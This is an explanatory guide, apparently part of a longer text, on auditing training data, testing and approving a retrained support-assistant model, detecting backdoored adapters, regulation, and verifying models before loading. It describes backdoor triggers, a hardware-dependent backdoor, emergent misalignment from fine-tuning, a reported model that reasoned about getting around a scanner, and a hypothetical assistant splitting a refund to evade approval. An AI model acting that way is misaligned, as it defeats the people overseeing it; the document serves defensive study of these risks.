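Other methods require less trust in the trainer. An auditor can use them to check whether the trainer used the June batch and, with much more difficulty, whether the trainer used any other data.

A model tends to fit recently seen examples unusually well for a while, so statistical tests on saved copies of its weights can show that it learned from a particular batch of data, such as June's. That evidence remains even if someone adds 250 fake examples. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that one such test could not reliably detect added data. To rule out undeclared data, an auditor has to account for every change between the known starting weights and the finished ones.

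| Method | What it can show | Largest model in the work discussed here | Extra cost | Can it rule out undeclared data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent logs | When someone made a claim, or which files a job opened | Doesn't depend on size | Very small | Only if every input passes through the logged system |
| Protected hardware | Which program ran, and on which inputs | About 2 billion weights | Under 8% of training time in early tests | Yes, if the chip is sound and the program has no other source of data |
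| Replay | That the repeated steps used the declared data | 14 billion weights, training an adapter | 13% to 50% for one 7-billion-weight model, plus the replay itself | Yes for the steps it covers |
| Cryptographic proof of every step | That the final weights follow from the declared data | Adapters for language models | About 17 to 31 seconds per step in one system | Yes |

None of these methods can detect fakes that got through intake as part of the declared batch, or a backdoor already in the base model.

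### Independent logs

The cheapest option is a record that the training team can't alter. A public transparency log fixes the date and content of an attestation, so the company can't replace it unnoticed after a complaint. But logging an attestation doesn't show that it is true.

Records from the storage service are more informative because they can list the files the training job opened. If the attestation names three batches and the job opened a fourth file, someone should explain why. An insider could get around this check by hiding fake conversations in the software package that the job opens anyway. At 2 KB each, 250 of them take up only 500 KB, which is easy to miss in a package of several gigabytes.

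Bills for computing time are too imprecise to help. If training takes six hours, 250 extra conversations among 200,000 add about 27 seconds.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design for parties that barely trust each other. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic between machines, would collect evidence separately from the people who evaluate it. Auditors would then pick random samples from records the trainer had already committed to and repeat the recorded computations on machines with no outside connection. A company checking its own monthly update would probably find this excessive.

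### Hardware that attests to what it ran

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The hardware calculates a digest of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. A customer can therefore check which program ran on someone else's machine.

Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs built *Atlas* around this idea. A monitoring program calculates digests of everything that enters a training pipeline, checks the protected environment, and follows the run. At the end, it signs a record of the inputs, outputs and environment with a key generated inside the protected area, then sends the record to a transparency log. A verification service later checks the signatures, compares the files with known good digests, examines the hardware evidence, and follows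 the links back through earlier stages.

The researchers tested the design on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and on models for ranking search results, some based on models with about 2 billion weights. Training took less than 8% longer in every test. They call these results preliminary and plan more extensive measurements. The design assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that the operators of the log and the verification service are honest. It does not address physical attacks or side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak secrets from a protected area.

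The *Atlas* prototype protected the main processor and its data transfers to GPUs, but support for attestation on GPUs was limited. NVIDIA's H100, a common training chip, encrypts data on its way from the processor. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much protected mode slows the newer chips when they answer requests. Throughput fell by about 1% to 3% with careful configuration and by 30% to 40% with standard configurations. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company. Their figures don't carry over directly to training, because part of the slowdown depends on how much encrypted traffic passes between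 GPUs, and training across several GPUs can produce a lot of it.

Some gaps remain on Blackwell. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer renting several GPUs can verify the processor and the GPUs' protected mode, but not the software that manages the connections between them or the routing tables in the switches. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that customers must trust the chip maker and its handling of keys, and that protection against skilled physical attacks is limited. It also reports that current systems generally don't suit models whose weights take up several terabytes, far more than the support assistant's 14 GB.

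Protected hardware can rule out undeclared data if the attested program accepts only files with declared digests and has no network access. Someone has to read the program to confirm this, because its digest shows only which program ran. The hardware will also attest to a program that contains 500 KB of fake conversations.

### Repeating part of the training

An auditor can also rerun parts of the training and compare the results. In Proof-of-Learning, a method from 2021, the trainer saves checkpoints, or copies of the model's state, along with the data used between them. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts small differences in the results. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck* that later researchers showed how to forge records that passed this check with less work than honest training takes.

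*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires an exact match instead. During fine-tuning, the trainer regularly saves a checkpoint with everything needed to resume, including the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data. The trainer also records the error and the size of the weight change at every step, and seals all these records with digests. The auditor chooses random steps only after the records are sealed, then restores the checkpoint before each one and repeats the training from there.

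In one test, researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps and planted three faults. The auditor drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven it checked, and rejected the eighth because the recorded size of the weight change was zero, while the auditor calculated about 0.085. Training took 363 seconds and the audit took 145. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 steps matched exactly when repeated on the same type of hardware and software. The settings that make exact matches possible and the record-keeping together slowed the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, with the largest slowdown for long texts.

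The chance of picking at least one bad step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where N is the number of steps, k the number of bad ones, s the number the auditor checks, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the auditor checks ten steps out of 200, the chance is 5% with one bad step and 41% with ten.

With 32 conversations per step, the June batch takes 6,250 steps. An insider who puts one fake into each of 250 steps corrupts 4% of them, so an auditor who checks 75 random steps has about a 95% chance of picking at least one corrupted step. If the insider puts all 250 fakes into eight steps, the chance drops to about 9%. The auditor would then have to check about 1,950 steps, nearly a third of the run, for a 95% chance. Replaying from a checkpoint helps a little because it also covers a few neighbouring steps. Concentrating the fakes might weaken the backdoor, but the auditor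 can't rely on that.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of finding faults by focusing their checks on steps with unusual records. This cut the time for a full audit by 49% in one case and 67% in another when the trainer had secretly quadrupled the learning rate. But the audit took 38% longer when the trainer had skipped updates, because those steps didn't stand out. The researchers also chose the number of checks knowing where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

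*SciCheck* combines replay with a statistical comparison against the verifier's own training run. The comparison exposed strong tampering, but only replay, which repeats the computation, caught fabricated runs that reused genuine measurements. The models had at most 500,000 weights. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as one retraining, mostly because of the verifier's own run.

### Fingerprinting every step

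Liu and Sharma record a small fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, along with digests of the data and the optimizer's state. The fingerprint at the start of each record must match the one at the end of the previous record, so a trainer can't insert an extra update between them. The system also repeats about 1% of updates, chosen at random after the trainer has committed to the results. With this system, training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

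The record also includes fingerprints of short passages from the training data, so an auditor can look up a test question and find out whether the model trained on that exact text. This check would miss a paraphrase, because its fingerprint would be different.

In tests that spread the changes evenly through the run, the system detected harmful amounts of added, removed or substituted data almost every time. Repeating 1% of updates gives a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of checking at least one of 250 bad updates, but only about an 8% chance if there are eight.

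The fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program, although a dishonest trainer would have good reason to try.

### Repeating the whole run

Replaying every training step removes the risk that a few bad ones go unchecked. Xia and colleagues repeated all 300 steps for the 14-billion-weight model and got an exact match every time. The support assistant's company could give the June batch, version 17 and the training code to a second team, which would repeat the run on the same type of GPU. If 250 undeclared conversations had influenced version 18, the second team's weights would almost certainly differ. A full replay roughly doubles the computation and adds the slowdown from exact settings, which may be practical for a monthly fine-tuning run but not for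 training a large model from scratch.

If the results differ, the company still has to find out who is right. *Verde* (2025) describes how to do this without a third complete run. The two trainers compare checkpoints to find the first step where they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. A referee repeats only that operation. The method requires at least one trainer to be honest. *Verde* also includes software that gives identical results on different hardware, but it takes about 60% longer for a Llama model with a billion weights.

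Donaghy and colleagues used a later version of that software for their 1.61-billion-weight model, whose training anyone can check step by step. Training took nearly 28 days on 48 GPUs, and they estimate that exact repeatability made it about five times as expensive as it would have been with optimised standard software. Outsiders can check the run only because all the data is public. The support assistant's company can't publish its customers' conversations, so it would need an auditor who is allowed to see them.

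An outside supplier might refuse to show an auditor its model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise called AFTUNE, in which the supplier fine-tunes on ordinary hardware and gives the customer digests of intermediate results. If the customer asks for a check, protected hardware repeats small blocks of the computation. Only those blocks need protected hardware, but the check can miss tampering in the blocks it doesn't repeat, and the customer still has to trust the chip.

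### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a computation was done correctly without showing them the data or the weights. They don't have to trust the trainer or the chip, or repeat any training. If the trainer proves every training step from known starting weights, the trainer can't have used undeclared data in those steps.

These proofs take so much computation that they have been limited to small models or restricted kinds of training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the last, and it often involves randomness. Early work in 2023 covered models as simple as logistic regression. Kaizen, a 2024 system for neural networks, needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an older image classifier. At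 that speed, proving 6,250 steps would take about 65 days.

Fine-tuning only an adapter leaves much less to prove. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 seconds for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. Anyone could then check the final proof on a laptop in about 0.2 seconds. If the support assistant's conversations average 500 tokens, the June batch contains 100 million tokens and would take about 48,800 such steps. Proving them one after another would take 9.5 days with the smaller adapter and nearly 18 with the larger one. A company that retrains monthly could just about finish before the next retraining, if each step took a similar time to prove for its model.

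Proofs are feasible for much larger models if they cover only how the finished model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the trainer first commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks the test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds, however long the training had been. The components were timed separately rather than as a complete proof, and the method uses a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers.

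In the Coalition's terms, this proves a property claim, not a provenance claim, so it can't rule out undeclared data.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that proofs could eventually cover the largest training runs. Liu and Sharma describe this work as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware. Proofs may be useful sooner for small models. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first such proof for XGBoost, a popular method for learning from tables of data. If the support assistant's company used XGBoost to decide which refund requests go to a person, it could prove to an auditor which records it had trained on without revealing them.

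## Testing and approving the retrained model

Version 18's attestation records what went into the model, but not whether the model answers customers well. Training ended on 3 July, and the release manager plans to decide by 9 July whether to approve it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to verify and test every new version before they approve or use it, so even a routine monthly update has to pass these checks.

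### The approval procedure

The company should set its pass marks before training starts. Anyone who already knows that version 18 lost 0.8 points will find it easy to argue that a 1-point loss is acceptable. The marks also need numbers. In joint guidance on AI in industrial plants, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre give the fictional example of a model that must warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, with only "rare" false alarms. A tester can check the 30-day requirement, but testers could reasonably disagree about how many false alarms count as "rare".

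For the support assistant, the rules might look like this.

| Step | Rule for version 18 | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The files match the training signature | A fault in the genuine files |
| Fixed tests | At least 90% of 2,000 questions correct | Errors on subjects the questions leave out |
| Comparison | At most 1 point worse than version 17 | Small losses that add up over several months |
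| Safety and security | No failures in 3,000 attempts to obtain an improper refund or another customer's details | A backdoor whose trigger nobody tries |
| Limited release | 5% of customers for three days, with no serious incident | Rare faults, and faults that customers notice weeks later |
| Decision | The release manager records the reasons and any exceptions | A manager who approves everything |

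The test service should run these tests on the exact files that customers will use. If the engineers compress the weights after testing, they have a different model, and its scores may differ.

A limited release follows the offline tests because customers ask things that no tester thought of. Under the approval of 9 July, version 18 will at first answer only 5% of customers, or about 1,000 conversations in three days. The engineers should assign each customer to one version, so that nobody gets two different answers about the same return. A shadow test is more cautious because both versions answer but customers see only version 17's reply. This avoids any harm to customers but doesn't show how they would react to version 18.

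The final decision belongs to someone who didn't train the model. US bank regulators call this kind of review "effective challenge". Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Standing is the easiest of these for companies to neglect. For example, OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite some expert testers' doubts.

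The record of the decision should include what version 18's registry entry already contains, plus the digest of the test set, every failed rule and the name of whoever accepted the failure. If the release manager waives a rule, the record should also include the reason. An auditor who sees the same rule waived four months in a row can then ask whether the company enforces it in practice.

### Why the test set needs protection

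Anyone who can edit the test's expected answers can make a bad model pass. An engineer who changed the expected answers to 50 of the 2,000 questions to match version 18's mistakes would raise that version's score by 2.5 points. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is itself poisoned or otherwise compromised.

The engineers should sign a manifest that covers the questions, the expected answers, the grading instructions and the version of any language model that does the grading. The test service checks the signature before each run and includes the manifest's digest in its report. Changing the grading model alone can shift every score, so the service then has to grade both model versions again.

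A signature doesn't keep the questions secret, so the account that runs training should have no access to the test set. But engineers learn a lot from reading the questions their model got wrong, so the usual solution is to keep two sets, one that the engineers can read and use every day, and another that only the test service can read and uses only for release decisions.

Even a secret test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the engineers train ten equally good candidates, which differ from one another about as much as versions 17 and 18 do, and release the one with the highest score. On average, luck alone will raise that score by about half a point. The effect grows with the number of candidates, so the test service should log how many it has scored.

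Test sets also go out of date. When the company shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, the correct answer no longer matches the old answer key. If 40 of the questions concern the returns period, version 18 loses two points for answering them correctly, which gives the outdated model an advantage. New products cause a less obvious problem, because a test set from January has no questions about a toaster that went on sale in May.

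One remedy is to replace a tenth of the questions every quarter and have staff review the remaining answers whenever a policy changes. Each revision gets a new digest and signature. The engineers then have to run both model versions on the revised set, because a score of 92.2% on the old questions can't be compared with a score of 91.4% on the new ones.

### Comparing versions 17 and 18

Version 18 answered 1,828 of the 2,000 questions correctly (91.4%), and version 17 answered 1,844 correctly (92.2%). Because both versions answered the same questions, the engineers can set aside those on which the versions agree.

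| | Version 18 right | Version 18 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 17 right | 1,784 | 60 |
| Version 17 wrong | 44 | 112 |

Only 104 questions separate the two. Version 17 alone was right on 60 and version 18 alone on 44, so the difference is

(44 − 60) / 2,000 = −0.8 percentage points

The 2,000 questions are a sample of everything customers might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different result. A 95% margin for the difference is approximately

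1.96 × √(60 + 44 − (60 − 44)²/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 1.0 percentage point

Version 18 may therefore be anywhere from 1.8 points worse to 0.2 points better. The test doesn't prove that the new version is worse, because this interval includes zero. The loss could still exceed the company's 1-point limit, so the test doesn't prove that the loss is acceptable either.

The release manager should require the bad end of the interval to lie within the limit, as regulators do when a drug company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. Version 18 does not yet meet this requirement. A common mistake is to approve a version because the difference is "not statistically significant", which makes smaller tests easier to pass. With 200 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the margin would be about 3.2 points, and almost any version would pass.

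More questions can settle the matter, but the number needed depends on the true difference. Suppose the engineers test both versions on 10,000 more questions that they kept out of training. Only version 17 is right on 275 of them, and only version 18 is right on 245. Version 18 therefore scores 0.3 points lower, with an interval from 0.75 points worse to 0.15 points better. It passes because the interval excludes a loss of 1 point or more. But if the true loss were 0.8 points, the engineers would need about 50,000 questions to show that it was under 1.

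Reading the 60 questions that version 18 newly got wrong is quicker and often more useful. If they are scattered across every subject, the change may be noise. Five more errors on the 100 product safety questions would lower that subject's score by 5 points but the overall score by only a quarter of a point, so each important subject needs its own limit on how far the score can drop. But with 20 such limits, if each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

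Some of the 104 disagreements may not be caused by retraining, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The engineers can measure this variation by running version 17 twice on the same questions. If its two sets of answers differ on 60 questions, much of the difference between the versions is probably random, and averaging several answers per question would give a clearer result.

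As with the monthly batches, comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow change. A company that accepts a 1-point loss every month can lose 12 points in a year without breaking its own rule. The engineers should also compare every candidate with one fixed older version, using questions whose right answers haven't changed.

### Safety tests and the rule of three

Safety tests look for failures that should almost never happen, such as revealing one customer's address to another. Here a clean result is harder to interpret than it seems. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

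p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

If a model passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. In a service with 200,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 200 failures a month. The engineers would need 300,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in 100,000. If the 1,000 conversations in the limited release produce no failures, the engineers can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.3%.

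The rule also requires independent tests. If the 3,000 attempts are 100 requests that a program reworded 30 times each, and the wording makes little difference, the engineers have in effect run about 100 tests and can claim no limit lower than 3%.

An assistant that can take actions needs tests of whole tasks as well as single replies. OpenAI describes a model that wrote in its reasoning that it was taking steps to get around a scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the result. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the incidents. The support assistant might similarly split a $200 refund, which needs a person's approval, into four $50 refunds, and a test that examines one action at a time would pass all four.

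The rule of three holds only for inputs like those in the test, so it is nearly worthless against a backdoor. An attacker chooses a trigger that testers are unlikely to type and then types it on purpose, so its frequency in ordinary conversation doesn't matter. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at 1,000 tests per second would take about 32 years. If none of the 3,000 test questions contains the trigger, the engineers would see the same clean results with or without the backdoor.

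### Looking for backdoors in the finished weights

Microsoft researchers argue that a practical backdoor detector can't assume anything about the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. They therefore ask whether backdoored models differ systematically from clean ones, and whether a program can use these differences to recover the trigger without too many false alarms. They report three observable signs of a backdoor.

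Other researchers examine the weights without running the model. This is easiest with LoRA adapters, the most common kind of adapter, because the file contains only what fine-tuning changed. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, start from the idea that a backdoor links one trigger to one response, so it may concentrate the change in a few strong patterns. Mathematicians can split any matrix of changes into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. One of the measures is

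concentration = largest singular value / sum of all singular values

An adapter with strengths of 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8, while one with strengths of 4, 3 and 3 has 0.4. The detector calculates five such statistics for each of four matrices in one late layer of the model, then feeds the 20 numbers into a simple classifier.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three open-weight models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per model. The classifiers made no errors on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters per model. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, an earlier version of the work that covered one of the models, reported 97% accuracy with fewer than 2% false positives on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. If both figures cover all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 errors, and at least half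 were probably missed backdoors.

The perfect score offers limited reassurance. By the rule of three, no errors in 50 adapters means only that the error rate is below about 6%. The test adapters also had the same two triggers as those used to fit the detector, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the results don't show how well it finds a new kind of backdoor. At least 1% of the training data behind each poisoned adapter was poisoned, so the test didn't cover a rate as low as 0.125%, which is 250 fakes among 200,000 conversations. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who did could try to spread the change across more patterns or matrices, and they leave open how well the detector would then work.

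To use this detector on the support assistant, the company would first have to train several hundred clean and poisoned adapters on its own base model. The detector would then examine the June adapter but not the base model.

False alarms matter most to anyone who screens many adapters. Suppose a hub holds 10,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned. A scan that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones produces 209 suspects, of which only 4% are poisoned. A second, slower test can shorten the list. If it clears 95% of the clean suspects but also three of the poisoned ones, 16 adapters remain, six of them poisoned. Reviewers can manage a list that short, but the two tests together have missed four poisoned adapters.

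*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2026, presents a two-stage approach to finding backdoored LoRA adapters before deployment. In any design where the second stage can clear a suspect, that stage can reduce false alarms but can also clear an adapter that has a backdoor. A company choosing a detector should ask for its false-alarm rate and the share of backdoors it catches, measured on kinds of backdoor that the developers didn't use to build it.

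Testing can also miss a backdoor if the model is tested on a different type of chip from the one it will run on. *Weight2Shell* (2026), from the security company CertiK, demonstrates a model that behaves normally on an NVIDIA GPU but runs a command on the host machine when the same weights run on an Apple chip. The two chips round some sums differently, as in the rounding example from the registry. The researchers found a reproducible difference and trained the model so that this difference determines whether a small part of the network, which they call a gate, suppresses the command.

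In this attack the weights are identical on both machines, so every digest and signature matches. The backdoor may stay dormant on the tester's laptop or the training cluster. CertiK recommends auditing a model where it will run. For version 18, that means testing on the same type of chip, with the same software and number format as the company's servers, and testing again if the company moves the model to different hardware.

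### Effects outside the subject of training

The June batch is about parcels, kettles and refunds, but research on fine-tuning gives good reason to test version 18 on other subjects too, because its behaviour there may also have changed.

Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, so the code alone didn't cause the change.

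The researchers also made a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present. Its answers to the unrelated questions turned hostile with the trigger and were almost always normal without it. Tests that don't include the trigger can therefore miss broad damage, just as they can miss any other backdoor.

Ordinary training data can also make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular datasets of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from about 5% to around 30%. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness can weaken a model's earlier training to refuse. Developers have since changed how they train for safety, so the size of the effect may differ in newer models. The mechanism is still a concern for a support assistant,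 because almost all of its training examples show an employee trying to say yes.

Version 18's safety tests should therefore include subjects that are not in the June batch, such as medical questions, requests for help with a crime, and political opinions. The engineers should run the same tests on the base model and version 17 to see whether the latest training caused a problem or an earlier model already had it.

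They should also ask each open-ended question several times. If a model answers a question badly 20% of the time, asking once will miss the problem 80% of the time, while asking ten times will miss it about 11% of the time. Multiple-choice tests take less effort to run, but a model can choose the right option and still write something harmful when asked an open-ended question.

The surprising results in Betley's experiment came from data that a reviewer could have recognised as bad. For the support assistant, the closest parallel is a batch of conversations in which employees mislead customers, for example by denying them refunds they are owed. Training on those conversations could change how the model behaves beyond its handling of refunds.

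### When a company needs outside approval

A retailer can usually retrain its own support chatbot without outside approval, unless a contract requires it. Retraining a model that reads medical scans, screens job applicants or assesses borrowers may need outside approval even without such a contract.

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its model often could therefore have to apply for every version. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (current version August 2025), the maker can instead submit a plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will carry out and test them, and their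 benefits and risks. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker doesn't need a new marketing application for each change it covers.

For a program that marks possible nodules on lung scans for a radiologist to check, a plan could cover retraining every quarter on scans from more hospitals, provided each version finds at least 94% of the nodules in a protected test set and doesn't raise more false alarms than the last. The maker couldn't use the plan to release a version that found only 92%. The plan also wouldn't cover retraining the program to decide by itself whether a nodule is cancerous, however well it did in tests, because that is a new medical use and the maker would have to apply again.

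The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach on a different timetable. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit assessment but not, normally, a shop's chatbot. An amendment called the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for high-risk AI built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay applies to most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains the rules on data and retraining.

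Once those duties apply, a provider has to assess whether its system meets the requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider settled in advance and documented don't count. A provider could therefore retrain a hiring tool every month within stated limits without a new assessment. It would need one if the tool were also used to choose which employees to dismiss. For most stand-alone uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

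Chapter III also requires training, validation and test sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and the provider has to examine them for bias. Providers of systems that keep learning must reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data. This matters for the hiring tool because, if an employer hires only the people it recommends, the next batch of data contains no evidence about how well the rejected applicants would have done.

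Systems already on the market when the duties begin get a grace period, and for most of them it lasts until their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats such a change as essentially the same as a substantial modification. A hiring tool released in early 2027 could therefore stay outside the new rules for years, until an unplanned retraining brings it under them.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the model risk guidance that had applied to US banks since 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, although the regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It doesn't require banks to get outside approval for a retrained model.

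The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate a model, generally before first use, by checking its design, performance and limits. How often they repeat this depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should tell the people relying on it about the limits, and consider restricting its use or watching it more closely. For a credit model that the bank retrains each quarter, it would be sensible to test the model on loans from a later period than the training data and compare predicted defaults with actual ones.

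The guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call new and rapidly evolving. It would therefore not cover a bank's own version of the support assistant, even if the assistant talked to customers about their loans. The regulators still expect the bank to use its general risk management to decide what controls such a system needs. The 2011 guidance is no longer in effect in late 2026, so it does not cover language models either.

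### Reviews between research, staff use and release

A developer can also require more than one approval for the same model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

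During research, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. The monitors need testing even if the retrained model behaves no worse than the last one, because it may write its reasoning differently, and a monitor tuned to the old version could then miss unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further safety tests and examines the alerts from employees' use. Outside parties also test its most capable models.

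OpenAI said it had held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That is some evidence that the reviews can delay a release, though it comes from the company, which also decides whether a model passes.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should check even earlier, by producing structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that other safety-critical industries use, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. It wants the check this early because a highly capable agent can do damage while it is still in training, before there is a finished version to approve.

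The support assistant doesn't need that much, but the company could adopt the middle stage. If its call-centre staff used version 18 for two days before any customer did, they would see its answers on real cases and could correct them before they caused harm. They would also notice problems that no score measures, such as the assistant starting to apologise in every sentence. The company would have to give staff an easy way to object and require the release manager to answer each objection in the record.

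## Verifying at deployment, tracing faults and rolling back

The approval of 9 July protects customers only if the company's servers load version 18 and nothing else, so each server has to check the model every time it starts.

### What a server checks before loading a model

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the server make three checks in a fixed order. The server first checks the signer's identity against a deployment policy, the company's rules for what may run. It then checks the files against the signed manifest, and finally checks any signed claims about training or tests against the same policy. The Coalition advises running these checks right after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

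For the support assistant, the policy could read:

1. Load a model only if the release service signed it. Nobody else's signature counts, including the training job's.
2. Just before loading, calculate the digest of every file. Each must match the signed manifest, and the folder must contain no other files.
3. The version must be on the current signed list of approved versions, and that list must not have expired.
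4. The training job must have attested to the data and code, and the test service to the scores. Both statements must name this version's digest, and the scores must reach the pass marks.
5. Refuse files that can run code when opened, and any model that needs its own code to load.
6. If a check fails or can't finish, don't load the model. Keep the version already running and alert the release team.

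The fourth and fifth rules can stop a model that the right party signed. In November, *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) described a group of servers that refused a model signed with the key they trusted, because the model's signed bill of materials listed its licence as GPL version 3 and the site allowed only Apache 2.0 and MIT.

Refusing usually causes little disruption, because version 17 is still running. It is a bigger problem for a server that has just started, which has no earlier version to keep. Its customers should go to another server or to staff.

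### Common mistakes

The most serious mistake is to accept any valid signature, including one that an attacker made with a new key. The policy has to name the release service as the required signer, and anyone who can edit that name has as much power as someone who can sign.

Checking the files only at download misses any later changes. If a server downloads version 18 on 9 July, someone edits a file on its disk on 15 July, and the server restarts on 20 July, it will load the edited file. Even a check at startup can fail if the program hashes the files and then reads them from disk again, because they could change between the two reads. It is safest to copy the files to storage that nobody else can write to, then hash and load that copy.

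Some teams verify the weights and forget the other files that come with them. The chat template, for example, is often in a separate file. It is a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, and it can insert instructions that the customer never sees. Model folders can also contain other program code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model from 24 November whose configuration file pointed to an attacker's Python code. Anyone who loaded it with the option that lets a model run its own code would have run a password stealer before reading any weights. Five hours later, the same account published a model with no weights, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. The site disabled the account's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog, the security company that discovered them, found no real victims.

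Teams often introduce a policy in a mode that logs failures without blocking anything, and then never turn on blocking. Mikhalev tests for this daily and on every change by offering the servers one good model and six faulty ones. The test passes only if the servers accept the good model and reject each faulty one under the rule it breaks. The reason for rejection matters, since a server that rejected an unsigned model only because its network connection had failed would accept the same model once the connection was restored.

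### Five malicious models among 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counts 2,428 downloads by the next day. The title overstates the number of victims, since one person can download a file several times. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

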